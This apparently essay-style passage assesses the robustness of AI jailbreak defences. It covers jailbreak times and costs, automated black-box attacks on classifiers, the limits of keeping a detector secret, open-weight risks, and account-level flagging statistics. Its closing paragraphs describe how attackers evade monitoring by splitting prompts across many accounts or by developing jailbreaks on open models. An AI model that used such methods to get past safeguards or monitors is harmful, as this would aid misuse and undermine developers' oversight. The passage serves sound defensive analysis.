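Even if a determined attacker will eventually get through, a detector can help by making the attack take longer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this delay by trying to break companies' safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and more than 7 hours in the second. AISI attributes such progress to extra layers of protection, including safety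 training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

Seven hours is still a short time for someone planning serious harm, and AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Progress was also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher (Davies, 2025), gives jailbreak times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack, since differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness in AISI's comparison.

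In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the time attackers reported needing to find a jailbreak rose and then fell across successive systems. They averaged 27 hours for each of four universal jailbreaks in the oldest system and took 100 hours to find the only one in its successor. For the final system, they needed 30 hours to find a single high-risk jailbreak, which was not universal. Attackers found few jailbreaks and estimated their own hours, so we can't tell from these figures which version was hardest to break.

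FAR.AI, a research organisation, measures how much money an attack costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of four leading models under the same conditions in July 2026. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A better-funded attacker may still break a model that withstood one set of tests. But the gap between models suggests that companies have considerable control over how much an attack costs.

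### Automation lowers the price of adapting

Attackers can now automate some of the work. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) reports that an automated attack found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, knowing only whether each attempt was blocked. The runs cost about $330 and $210, respectively. In Anthropic's 2025 public test, thousands of hours of human effort produced only one universal jailbreak.

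Those prices cover running the attack but not developing it, which took AISI months. Even with AISI's help, a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it. Few attackers could reproduce it without the code, which AISI has withheld.

*Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised new attack algorithms that succeeded on up to 80% of test requests against an open safety model, compared with at most 50% for existing algorithms. The agents needed access to the model's weights. The paper argues that tests of new defences should at least include this kind of automated research.

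Automated attackers have also caught up with people in some settings. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that an automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of tests, while human participants as a group succeeded in all of them. By July 2026, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) had reported that an attacking model trained at OpenAI found more successful prompt injections than human testers did. The two results come from different tests, so they don't measure the speed of progress. Training OpenAI's model took about as much computing power as some of the company's largest training runs of that type, which is more than most attackers have. OpenAI uses the model to find weaknesses in its own models and train them to resist such attacks, so automation helps defenders as well.

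### Does secrecy help?

Published tests suggest that keeping a detector secret gives limited protection. Against one prompt injection detector, Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Secrecy therefore stopped about one in five of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

Hiding the detector helped even less in one of the image tests. Carlini and Wagner attacked a detector they hadn't seen by practising on one they had trained on different data. The attack worked 98% of the time, the same as with no detector, and needed alterations only 4% larger. The practice detector was similar enough to the real one because both were trained with the same method. A company would therefore have to hide its training method and data as well as the finished detector.

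A detector also becomes less secret with use. Each time a service blocks or answers a prompt, it reveals something about the detector, and AISI's automated attack needed only that information. How long a detector stays secret therefore depends partly on how many attempts the company allows.

### Limits on access

Companies can limit attackers' options by keeping a model's weights private. When the weights are public, anyone can undo the training that makes the model refuse and switch off any detectors around it. The developer can't repair a copy that someone has already downloaded. Davies estimated that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. AISI also warns that letting customers fine-tune a closed model may create weaknesses that are hard to fix.

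Keeping the weights private doesn't stop most jailbreaks, however. Xu and colleagues surveyed published attacks and found that most require only sending prompts and reading the answers. But without the weights, an attacker who wants to test a prompt against the real system has to send it to the company. The company can then record failed attempts and change its defences when it discovers a successful one. After AISI shared its automated attack, Anthropic and OpenAI added protections against it.

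### The trail across an account

Repeated attempts can reveal an attacker even if the detector misses nearly all of them. Suppose a detector flags 5% of an attacker's prompts and 0.05% of harmless ones, and each account sends 200 prompts. An attacker's account then averages ten flags and a harmless account 0.1. If the company reviews every account with at least three flags, it will review more than 99% of attackers' accounts and about one in 6,500 harmless accounts. If one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, about two in five of the reviewed accounts would be attackers'. If the company instead reviewed every flagged prompt individually, only about one in 100 would come from an attacker.

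This calculation assumes that flags are independent. But a virologist might ask many harmless questions that all look suspicious for the same reason, so a real system would flag more innocent accounts than the calculation predicts. The system could reduce these errors by giving less weight to repeated flags on similar prompts.

AISI's automated attack is some evidence that searching for a jailbreak leaves such a trail. The attack sent about 660,000 queries to Anthropic's system and 800,000 to OpenAI's. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* reports that the finished prompts are hard to stop one at a time, but that the search for them sets off a relatively large number of flags. AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans and expects that an ordinary account would probably have lost access, so it recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions. This form of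 the tension between strength and stealth is more dependable, because an attacker can hide the final prompt much more easily than the failed attempts that led to it.

Companies already ban whole accounts on a large scale. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025 in its January edition and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 in its July edition. These totals don't show how many jailbreakers Anthropic caught, because the company also bans accounts for other reasons, such as use from unsupported regions.

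They also don't give a clear rate of false alarms. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of appeals but only 0.4% of all bans. The share of mistaken bans could be higher, since many people may never appeal.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and attempts at biological misuse. The cases show that investigators can find and stop some attackers, but a company can't count the operations it missed.

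An attacker can weaken account-level monitoring by dividing the work among many accounts. In the example above, none of 100 accounts that each send two prompts could reach three flags. The company would have to link the accounts through payment details, timing or similarities between prompts. If the attacker instead develops a working prompt on an open model or copies someone else's finished jailbreak, the company has no such series of prompts to trace.
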